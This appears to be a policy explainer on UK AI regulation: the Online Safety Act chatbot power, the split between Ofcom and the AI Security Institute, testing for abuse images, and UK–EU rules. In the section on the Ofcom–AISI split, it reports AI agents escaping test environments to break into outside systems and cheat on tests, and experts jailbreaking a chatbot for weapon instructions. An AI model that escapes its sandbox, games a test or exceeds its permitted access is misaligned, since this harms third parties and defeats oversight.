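The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Other amendments in the set would have outlawed coercive design and made senior executives personally liable, according to the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones in the Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament.

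Peers had heard in person from Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after a chatbot had, in Kidron's words, "captured" and coerced him. Kidron also cited a report by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help someone prepare for a shooting in the United States. The tests are good evidence that those chatbots' safeguards could fail, but not evidence of how often people ask such questions or whether an answer has led to an attack.

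When the bill returned to the Commons, the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage argued for testing first. In the debate, published by Parallel Parliament, she said that nobody waits for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features, and that the government's plan focused too much on taking down illegal content afterwards.

This was partly unfair to the government. Section 216A can impose duties on the design of an AI service, and it can require a risk assessment, though only in relation to illegal content and priority offences. The comparison with aircraft also overstates what Kidron's amendment would have done. A regulator has to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, but under the amendment a chatbot company would have carried out its own assessment. The law on medical devices is a closer British model for an independent check before release.

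The first offence was the weakest part of the amendment. It would have made a company guilty if its chatbot produced the prohibited content, even if the company had not been careless and the failure had happened only once. AISI's experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested by December 2025, so the suppliers of almost every leading chatbot could have faced prosecution. The other two offences were more practical, because a company can carry out a risk assessment and act on what it finds even if it can't promise that no user will get round its safeguards.

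Jones rejected the amendments, arguing mainly that regulation was more proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies abroad. The second reason is less reassuring because Ofcom has had difficulty collecting fines from overseas providers. Criminal law would not solve this either, since it may be just as hard to bring an executive in another country before a British court.

She also argued that the government's power was broader, because Kidron's amendments would not cover image generators or AI toys such as Gabbo. That seems right for an image generator that does not hold conversations, but less convincing for a talking toy, since the amendment quoted above defined a chatbot as generative AI that mimics human conversation.

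Kidron accepted that the government's power was broad but thought it did not commit the government to anything. Officials had told her that they meant to narrow it and could not guarantee which services the final rules would cover. She pointed out that the clause would not help a family with a complaint, because Ofcom does not resolve individual cases and the police cannot pursue a chatbot. In March she called the plan for another consultation "kicking the problem down the road". The minister asked peers for more time to get the rules right. The consultation then opened more than seven months after Royal Assent, so her criticism has held up well, at least on speed.

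### The objection to Henry VIII powers

Section 216A is a Henry VIII power because ministers can use it to change an Act of Parliament without passing another one. In the Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament, one peer warned that the House should "think very carefully" before granting such powers over such a sensitive subject. The same peer teased the Conservatives for objecting to these powers after using plenty of them in office. Kidron complained that one minister could undo eight years of parliamentary debate on online safety.

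The government did not dispute the label, and its memorandum refers to the "Henry VIII nature of the power". It defended the choice by arguing that the technology was changing quickly, that the evidence for detailed duties did not yet exist, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take longer. It also said the power was predictable because the new duties would resemble existing ones.

Kidron exaggerated when she said that Parliament would have no oversight, because either House can refuse to approve the regulations, as the minister reminded her. But Parliament generally has to accept or reject regulations as a whole, whereas it can amend a bill line by line. If peers liked the new duties but thought the exemptions too generous, they would have to either approve both or leave the chatbots unregulated, and few would choose the second.

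Parliament also had little time to examine the power itself. Ministers proposed it on 2 March, among what *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) called the final amendments for the bill's report stage in the Lords. The bill had already been through the Commons, so MPs first considered the power on 14 April, as one of 532 Lords amendments (House of Commons Library, 2026).

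The government's seven-month delay weakens its argument that it needed the power to act quickly. A short bill might have passed through Parliament in that time, and MPs and peers could have amended the definition of an AI service and the exemptions. The power's lasting advantage is that ministers can update the rules for new kinds of AI product without finding parliamentary time for another bill.

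### Children, and the harms that remain legal

Section 216A covers only illegal content and priority offences, so the December proposals would not extend the Online Safety Act's separate duties to protect children from legal but harmful material. The table shows how the power would apply to some invented chatbot replies.

| What the chatbot does | Could regulations under section 216A cover it? |
|---|---|
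| Makes a fake nude of a user's colleague | Yes, because the image is illegal |
| Plans a series of fraudulent phone calls | Yes, because the user is preparing a priority offence |
| Urges an adult to kill himself | Yes, but the regulations may have to settle whose intent counts |
| Gives a 15-year-old a plan for starving herself | Probably not, because the advice is harmful but legal |
| Tells an adult to stop taking her heart medicine | Probably not, unless another offence is involved |
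| Encourages a lonely user to talk to it for six hours a day | No |

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in April 2026, gives ministers separate powers over children's use of online services. The law firm CMS (2026) describes it as one of two fast routes to new rules, alongside the power over illegal AI content. Osborne Clarke says it prepares the way for a possible ban on children's access to social media, and ministers have since announced a ban for under-16s.

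The News International reports that ministers also plan to ban sexual chatbot conversations with under-18s and make services impose breaks on these users. These rules would cover harms that section 216A cannot. Written erotica is legal, and a chatbot cannot commit a grooming offence because it is not a person, so its sexual conversation with a 14-year-old may involve no illegal content.

A compulsory break is a limited remedy for dependence, because a child could return to an AI companion an hour later, and the companion could still be designed to make her want to. Kidron's proposal on coercive design addressed the cause more directly, but Parliament would have had to define coercion in a way that distinguished manipulative chatbots from friendly ones.

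Section 72 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act also lets ministers set the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. They can choose any age from 13 to 16, either for all such services or for particular types. If ministers chose 16 for chatbots, a company that relied on consent to use a 14-year-old's conversations would have to ask her parents, but the change would not affect what the chatbot told her.

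To apply rules for under-18s, a service has to know which users are under 18. Section 72 lets ministers make rules on age verification, and a chatbot company that verifies ages might have to check adults too. Some adults would object to showing their face or passport to a company that also holds their private conversations.

Bringing standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act could also help investigators after a child has died. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom of most deaths of children aged 5 to 17, so that Ofcom can order online services to keep the child's data. Ministers can name services that will receive these orders automatically, but according to the government's memorandum, they can name only services regulated by the Online Safety Act. A standalone chatbot outside that Act would therefore not receive an automatic order,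 even if the child had used it regularly. Most of these provisions were not in force when the 2026 Act passed.

These plans would do less for adults. The December proposals would not stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a lonely adult to depend on it, as long as what it wrote was legal. The Online Safety Act mostly leaves adults to make their own choices about legal content on social media, and there is a reasonable argument for doing the same with chatbots. That argument is weaker when the chatbot has been designed to keep them talking, and when someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge its advice.

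## How the work is divided between Ofcom and the AI Security Institute

Ofcom regulates online services, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models behind some of them. OpenAI deals with Ofcom because ChatGPT searches the web, and with AISI because GPT-6.2 Astra went there before its release. Neither body is responsible for AI safety as a whole, so a dangerous product may concern both, one or neither.

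| | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An Act of Parliament | No Act; it works by agreement with developers |
| What it examines | Services, and how their providers manage risk | Models and their safeguards |
| When it acts | Mostly once the public is using a service | Often before release, if the developer agrees |
| Power to demand information | Yes, through legally binding notices | None |
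| Power to stop something | It can order a provider to fix a breach, and ask a court to block a service | None; it can only advise |
| Penalties | Fines, with a maximum of £18 million or, if it is more, a tenth of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue | None |
| Publication | Investigations, decisions, codes and guidance | Selected test results, without some details of its methods |

Ofcom does not approve AI products in advance. Its AI strategy describes a "bias against intervention" and leaves companies free to deploy AI if they are confident they can do so responsibly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom has strong powers but usually uses them late. AISI often sees a model earlier and understands it better, but the developer can ignore its advice.

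In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) recalled Britain's first factory inspectors, appointed in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has plenty of expertise but no law to enforce.

### A chatbot that encourages suicide

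Ofcom cannot act if a standalone chatbot encourages someone in despair to end their life. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom as saying it "can only take action on online harms covered by" the Online Safety Act.

If the chatbot searches the web or lets users share its answers, Ofcom can demand the provider's risk assessment and investigate its systems. But Ofcom may be unable to act over the message itself, because the main safety duties may not cover a private answer, and the message may not be illegal if nobody intended to encourage suicide. The regulations planned for 2027 could settle both points and extend the Act to standalone chatbots.

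AISI could test how the underlying model responds to people in distress, if the developer agreed, but could not make the developer change the model. Since 2025 AISI has concentrated on national security and crime, so a model could do well in AISI's main tests and still respond badly to someone in crisis.

The man's family could sue, but they would have to prove that the chatbot contributed to his death. If the chatbot is standalone, neither Ofcom nor AISI can currently make the company fix it before someone else receives a similar message.

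### An image model that can produce child abuse material

The police have the clearest power over AI-generated sexual images of children, because making or possessing them is a crime. Ofcom can act against a service on which people share such images. If an image generator does not let users share pictures, Ofcom can enforce little beyond age checks, which would not stop an adult from making abuse images.

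The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025. It had acted on 199 in the same months of 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Each report covers a web page, which may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the share in the most severe category rose from 41% to 56%. The increase in reports shows that the IWF found AI material on more pages, but not that the total amount doubled.

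The direct way to test whether a model's filters block child sexual abuse images is to try to generate one, but the tester commits a crime if the filters fail. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods instead.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* offers a way round this by letting ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers. Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026. Before testers can use the defence, ministers must make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve. A Secretary of State must then authorise each tester, which does not require a parliamentary vote.

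The defence can cover investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to make illegal images, and testing whether an ordinary tool could make them. It can also apply to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent.

The government has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. According to its memorandum on the power, ministers could also authorise staff in the Home Office or another department, which could include AISI. AISI expects only a "small number" of authorisations, so a university laboratory or start-up may not get one. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI is helping the Home Office design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing of researchers who have to look at the results.

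The permission does not oblige anyone to test a model, and neither Ofcom nor AISI can currently order a developer to do so. The new offence of making or supplying an abuse-image generator would not normally change this. It had not come into force by August 2026, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

The law on that offence also gives Ofcom's staff firmer protection than AISI's, although AISI specialises in testing models. Ofcom's staff have a specific defence if they handle an abuse-image generator as part of their online safety work, and the intelligence agencies have one too. AISI's staff have no defence of their own, so they would need an authorisation or would have to rely on a general defence for people working to prevent or investigate crime.

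Testing before release would also miss what people do to a model afterwards. AISI accepts that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download and alter it. AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, have published a voluntary protocol for developers and model-hosting websites that covers monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse. The new offence gives those websites a legal reason to cooperate. A site that unknowingly hosts a user's abuse-image generator is protected only if it promptly removes the tool, or disables access to it, once the site knows what the tool is.

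### A model that gives useful help towards a biological weapon

AISI is the main body here. In May 2026 The Star reported that four AISI experts had tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax for use as a weapon. They asked for the ingredients in various ways and, when the chatbot refused, used a custom algorithm.

If an attack like this works before release, AISI can tell the developer, which can then strengthen its filters. If the developer releases the model anyway, AISI can warn ministers, but they have no power under UK law to stop it. The release may break the developer's Seoul commitments, though the developer set the relevant threshold itself.

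Ofcom has little role in such a case today. If someone posted the instructions on a forum, the forum's owner might have to remove them as terrorist content. But Ofcom has no power over an unreleased model, and its power over a chatbot's private answer is as doubtful here as in the suicide case.

The planned regulations could give Ofcom a larger role. Under section 216A, ministers can require AI companies to reduce the risk that people will use their services to commit priority offences, which include terrorism offences. A company might then have to show Ofcom that it had taken reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from helping a terrorist make a weapon. Ofcom would have to judge whether those steps were good enough, but most of the government's experience of testing such steps is at AISI.

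### An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of whether they could hack a simulated target. According to eWeek, the models used a previously unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet. They then exploited a series of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to the test so they could cheat.

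On 6 August, Meta disclosed another such incident, in which one of its models exploited a weakness in an outside service after a security firm misconfigured a test.

Ofcom could not have used the Online Safety Act against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The models were taking an internal test, so there was no public service to regulate, and the harm did not come from content that users saw. Ofcom also regulates the security of telecoms networks and some other digital infrastructure under separate laws. If the agents had broken into a British phone network, Ofcom could have investigated whether the network's owner had protected it properly, but those laws would not have made the company whose AI carried out the attack answerable for it.

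A criminal case would also be difficult. Hacking offences generally require that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI's staff do not appear to have intended the attack. Both companies are based in the United States, so the British authorities had little connection with the case.

AISI could study the behaviour, and later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations. But AISI had no power to enter OpenAI's offices, demand its records or make the company suspend testing. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it.

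In response to the incidents, the government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which *Computer Weekly* likened to first responders for cyberattacks, according to Rough. Such a team could be useful when an agent is still active on someone else's network, because people need to find it, cut off its access and keep records of what it did. Much of this depends on the developer, which holds the agent's logs and can shut it down. Rough mentions no new legal powers for the team. Without them, it would have to rely on companies to hand over their logs voluntarily.

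It would be sensible to keep the team separate from AISI, because an organisation should not be the only investigator of its own accidents. In July, an agent that AISI was testing took action in the real world during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI could not be certain when the agent had understood this, or how far it had believed that it was still in a fictional test. AISI disclosed more than the law required by publishing a technical report on the incident and, on 1 October, describing the security changes it had made and "the work that remains".

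### What the two bodies share

Ofcom and AISI's best-documented cooperation is on cyber security. In April 2026, AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at exploiting software weaknesses than any model AISI had assessed before. On 21 April, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) used that finding to warn operators of essential services of an "urgent challenge". Natalie Black is the Ofcom director responsible for infrastructure, so the warning went to companies whose security Ofcom regulates.

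In this case the division of labour worked well. AISI measured what the model could do, and Ofcom told the companies that might have to defend themselves against it. According to its strategy, Ofcom coordinated its updates to companies with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ofcom also works with both on technical standards, and with AISI on "knowledge exchange" about shared interests, including AI safety.

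There is no known formal agreement between Ofcom and AISI on sharing information, and no known Ofcom investigation has used AISI's unpublished results. Ofcom has a more structured relationship with the data protection, competition and financial regulators, its fellow members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum, which does not include AISI, publishes a yearly work plan and has studied AI agents.

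Ofcom also has its own technical staff. Its Online Safety Technology Lab examines tools such as content moderation software and watermarks, the hidden marks that can identify a picture as AI-made. In one experiment, Ofcom's researchers tested how far people could remove common watermarks. In the investigation of X, Ofcom planned to have its own researchers test Grok. Ofcom therefore does not need AISI for every technical question, but testing the safeguards of a frontier model is more specialised.

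Closer cooperation would help Ofcom decide whether a company took proportionate steps against a risk, because AISI often knows which safeguards work and how much effort it takes to get past them. But developers show AISI their models voluntarily. If AISI passed a damaging result to a regulator that could fine the developer, the developer might refuse access next time.

AISI could tell Ofcom what good safeguards can achieve in general, without sharing any particular company's results. Ofcom could use this information to write its codes, and could send a company an information notice if it needed evidence for an investigation. This arrangement would matter more if the planned regulations made Ofcom responsible for standalone chatbots, because Ofcom would then be judging the safeguards of many of the models that AISI tests.

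### Two departments in place of one

Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was also responsible for online safety policy. Andy Burnham abolished the department soon after he became Prime Minister. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Ofcom remains an independent regulator, but DCMS is now the lead department for the law that Ofcom enforces.

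The work is also divided between ministers. Narayan is Minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Ian Murray is the online safety minister at DCMS, under Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State. Narayan said in his October speech that he was working "hand in glove" with Nandy on new harms from AI.

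The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought DSIT had been "a department that made sense" because it brought related policies together. RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* was more favourable to the changes, arguing that DCMS could make scattered work on threats such as disinformation more coherent. Both could be right, because they were considering different subjects. Moving online safety closer to media policy helps with disinformation but separates online safety from the government's main source of expertise on AI models.

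The abolition of DSIT caused some early confusion. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported in August that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written to three secretaries of state to ask what the abolition meant in practice. Nearly three months after the changes, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee still could not tell which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. Its letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked about a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's image or voice), which the government had originally planned for that summer. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, but the letter does not show that it did.

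The split has had less effect on safety. It did not change Ofcom's powers or give AISI any, and most of the gaps in the four cases already existed when one department handled both subjects. AISI may have gained from the move because it is now closer to the Prime Minister, and its directors took their November warning about AI development directly to him. But the Cabinet Office also promotes the use of AI across the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to find opportunities for growth. AISI still works alongside people whose job is to promote the technology it tests, as it did at DSIT.

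The split is more likely to cause trouble when a decision needs both departments. DCMS is consulting on the chatbot regulations, but AISI, in the Cabinet Office, knows more about what developers can do to make a model refuse dangerous requests. If DCMS writes the duties without AISI's advice, it could demand safeguards that no company can provide, or accept weaker ones than the best companies already use.

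Responsibility for permitting tests for abuse images is also shared. In November 2025, the government announced that the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary would choose the testers. There is no longer a Technology Secretary. The Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any Secretary of State, so the Home Secretary can still authorise testers, but ministers will have to decide who takes over the Technology Secretary's part in choosing them.

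## How UK and EU rules differ for the same AI company

Pennyfield, a hypothetical London company, trains a frontier model and uses it to build a chatbot that can search the web. It launches both products in London and Paris, selling access to the model and offering the chatbot to the public. EU law imposes safety duties on the company for both products, while UK law does so only for the chatbot.

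### The model

Under the EU's AI Act, Pennyfield must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and tell companies that build on the model what they need to know to use it properly. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

The EU's AI Act places further duties on a company if its model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Engineers often estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the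 threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted more than 30 models above the threshold by May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

The amount of computing used in training is a crude measure of danger, since newer methods can produce a more capable model with less of it. Pennyfield can therefore argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below it. But a developer can calculate the amount in advance. Pennyfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the EU may learn of the model well before the public does.

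| | Releasing the model in Paris | Releasing it in London |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Required for any general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source ones | No equivalent duty |
| Tests for severe risks | Required if the model poses systemic risk | Voluntary, including any testing by AISI |
| Serious incidents | The developer must report them to the EU's AI Office if the model poses systemic risk | No equivalent duty |
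| Cyber security | Required for the model and the hardware it runs on if the model poses systemic risk | Voluntary code of practice |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None for these matters |

General laws, such as data protection law, still apply in London.

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers mostly the same topics as the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

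The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. If Pennyfield had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that this did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The main delay was to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. Hiring software is one of those uses, so a job applicant in Paris will also have to wait for the Act's protection against biased tools.

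The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, a part of the Commission. When it supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models, the Office can request information, carry out inspections, appoint outside experts and impose fines, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, whereas AISI has none of these powers.

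The UK gained access to some models before the EU. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 11 May, the European Commission was still in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their latest models, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so this is evidence that voluntary cooperation can secure access sooner than legislation, but not that it works better once the Commission can enforce the rules.

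### The chatbot

Pennyfield's chatbot can count as a search engine under both the Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, because it searches the web. On launch day the UK's rules are probably stricter. They require Pennyfield to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content in search results even if the chatbot has few users, provided it has the necessary links with the UK. The EU's most demanding rules start at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Below that, a search engine has only basic duties, such as giving a point of contact and publishing transparency reports.

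ChatGPT has passed that threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* records that it became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service under these rules. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

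The Digital Services Act's mention of well-being could make a large difference, because it means OpenAI has to consider harms such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely adult to depend on it. The Online Safety Act does little about that kind of harm.

It is less clear whether this applies to a conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million search users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued three years earlier that ChatGPT could count as a search engine, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the remaining questions. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", a description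 that might support a wide interpretation. The same problem exists in the UK, where lawyers disagree about whether an answer composed by a chatbot is a search result.

The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover. Ofcom can fine it up to 10%, but counts only revenue from the services that the Act regulates. If Pennyfield earned half of its €2 billion from the chatbot, the maximum fine would be €120 million in the EU and about €100 million in the UK.

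### Grok and the ban on nudification tools

The European Commission opened its investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the UK, X had to reassess its risks before a significant change, but did not have to send Ofcom the result unless asked.

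Reports to a regulator achieve little if they omit the main risk. Suzanne Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that users made and spread at least 23,000 such images with Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely related to it.

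An EU official told reporters in January that X's first fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. But by early December neither the Commission nor Ofcom had decided whether X had broken the law. Other EU cases have also been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of those advertisements used AI to impersonate public figures.

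The EU has moved faster than the UK to regulate the standalone image generators that Ofcom could not investigate over illegal images. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a new ban took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies whether or not users can share the results on the service. The UK opened its consultation on rules for such generators six days after the ban took effect.

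The ban covers tools built to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company supplying it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of those steps, including filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to detect abuse. A careful company would therefore not break the ban just because one user got past its safeguards. The main problem with Baroness Kidron's first proposed offence in the UK was that such a company could have broken the law in this way. The EU ban also allows testing whether a system can make child abuse images, where national law permits it.

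Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Enforcing the ban will be harder than passing it. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began. It is too early to call the ban a failure, but many of these sites may prove as hard to fine as the overseas providers that have not paid Ofcom.

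### Why EU rules still bind a London company

Pennyfield cannot avoid the AI Act by staying in London. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Whether the Digital Services Act applies likewise depends on where a service's users are.

Unlike a rival in Paris, Pennyfield must appoint a representative in the EU before it sells its model there, because Brexit left it outside the EU. The UK also has no vote when the EU changes these rules.

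The AI Act can apply even to a British company that sells no AI in the EU. If a London recruitment agency uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Lyon, the Act can cover the agency because someone in the EU uses the system's output.

### Northern Ireland

The Windsor Framework lists the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland. If the EU amends or replaces a law on the list, Northern Ireland must normally follow the change, though members of its Assembly can object, as Deb and McManus (2026) explain in *European Commission Work Programme 2027*. To add a completely new law, the UK and the EU must agree in their Joint Committee.

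A small part of the AI Act already applies because it amends laws on the list. In *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025), the Council of the European Union argues that most of the rest should be added too, but only where it sets conditions for selling products or concerns services that may affect the movement of products. The addition would clearly affect a company selling a robot with AI safety controls, but it might not affect Pennyfield, whose chatbot people use online.

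DSIT explained in a memorandum on another EU law that the Assembly must pass a motion with cross-community consent, meaning support from both unionists and nationalists, before British ministers can agree to such an addition. Ministers can go ahead without that motion only if they think the law would create no new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain, or in exceptional circumstances.

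UK and EU officials had the AI Act on their agenda on 7 May 2026, according to the UK government's *Specialised Committee on the implementation of the Windsor Framework* (2026). The UK had still not decided in August. On 10 November the Joint Committee added two new EU laws to the list, through the Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) and *Decision No 4/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026). Neither title names the law it added, so a company selling AI products in Northern Ireland would need to read both decisions to check whether the August position still holds.

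Applying the Act in Northern Ireland may make little difference to companies that already export to the EU. In Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, the lawyer Barry Scannell called adding it "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" in commercial terms, because those companies must comply anyway. It would matter more to a small Belfast firm that sells only within the UK.

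### Whether EU rules protect people in the UK

Machinery is the best example of EU rules protecting people in Great Britain, where those rules have no legal force. The Cabinet Office (2026) told a Northern Ireland Assembly committee that most UK machinery suppliers trade with the EU and will probably meet its AI requirements as normal business practice. Great Britain also still accepts machines with the EU's CE safety mark. A factory in Leeds may therefore buy a machine that meets the EU's AI rules, although British law does not require the machine to meet them. The example is narrow, since the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade thinks few machines currently use AI in a way that would trigger those rules.

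People in the UK may also benefit if EU law makes Pennyfield test its model for dangerous abilities and protect the weights from theft, provided they get the same version. The EU's rules on sharing information are less certain to help them. Pennyfield must report a serious incident to the AI Office, but the AI Act does not give AISI a right to see the report. The Act also gives a British shop that builds on the model no right to the model's documentation, although Pennyfield might find it easier to give all its customers the same documents.

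The chatbot is different, because a company can easily change what it shows people in each country. X reportedly stopped Grok from undressing people in images in places where this was illegal, rather than everywhere. Pennyfield could add compulsory breaks or stronger filters to the French version of its chatbot but not the British one. A British user who thought this unfair could complain to Ofcom, but Ofcom does not enforce EU law.

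Pennyfield could also keep its model out of the EU. Its British customers would then get the model without the EU's safeguards, unless Pennyfield chose to keep them.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

The UK has also declined to sign some international statements on AI, even ones with no legal force. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the UK and the United States refused.

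The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. The government's explanation is at least consistent with its decision later that week to rename the AI Safety Institute and focus it more on security.

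Signing would not have created any duties for Pennyfield. The refusal did more diplomatic harm, because the UK had started the summit series at Bletchley Park and had persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration there.

### Whether lighter rules attract investment or earlier releases

British ministers have argued since 2023 that freedom from EU rules is good for business. If they are right, companies should launch products earlier in the UK or invest more there.

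Some early launches support the claim. Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in the UK in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Anthropic launched its Claude chatbot in the UK in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. But both cases came before the AI Act entered into force, and Bard reached the EU only after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. The UK had kept almost the same data protection law, so companies may have been reacting to regulators rather than to differences in the rules.

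Other launches count against the idea that the UK regularly gets frontier models before the EU. OpenAI withheld its video generator, Sora, from both the UK and the EU in December 2024, and released it in both the following February. It launched GPT-5 in both in August 2025, five days after the EU's duties on new general-purpose models began. A few launches are not enough to settle the question, particularly as companies have reasons to blame regulation for delays that had other causes.

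The investment figures are also inconclusive. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies in 2024 at about $4.5 billion in the UK and $2.6 billion in France. Sweden, an EU member with less than a sixth of the UK's population, attracted $4.3 billion. The UK was ahead of France long before their AI rules diverged. At the Paris summit France announced €109 billion of planned AI investment, and American technology companies promised the UK £31 billion that September. These are promises rather than spending, but the AI Act did not stop investors from planning to invest in France.

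Lighter British rules may not attract frontier developers. Pennyfield wants customers in the EU, which has about 450 million people to the UK's 69 million, so it must meet the EU's requirements wherever it is based, and the lighter rules save it little. They help a company that sells only in the UK, such as a start-up making software for British councils, but such a company is unlikely to train a frontier model.

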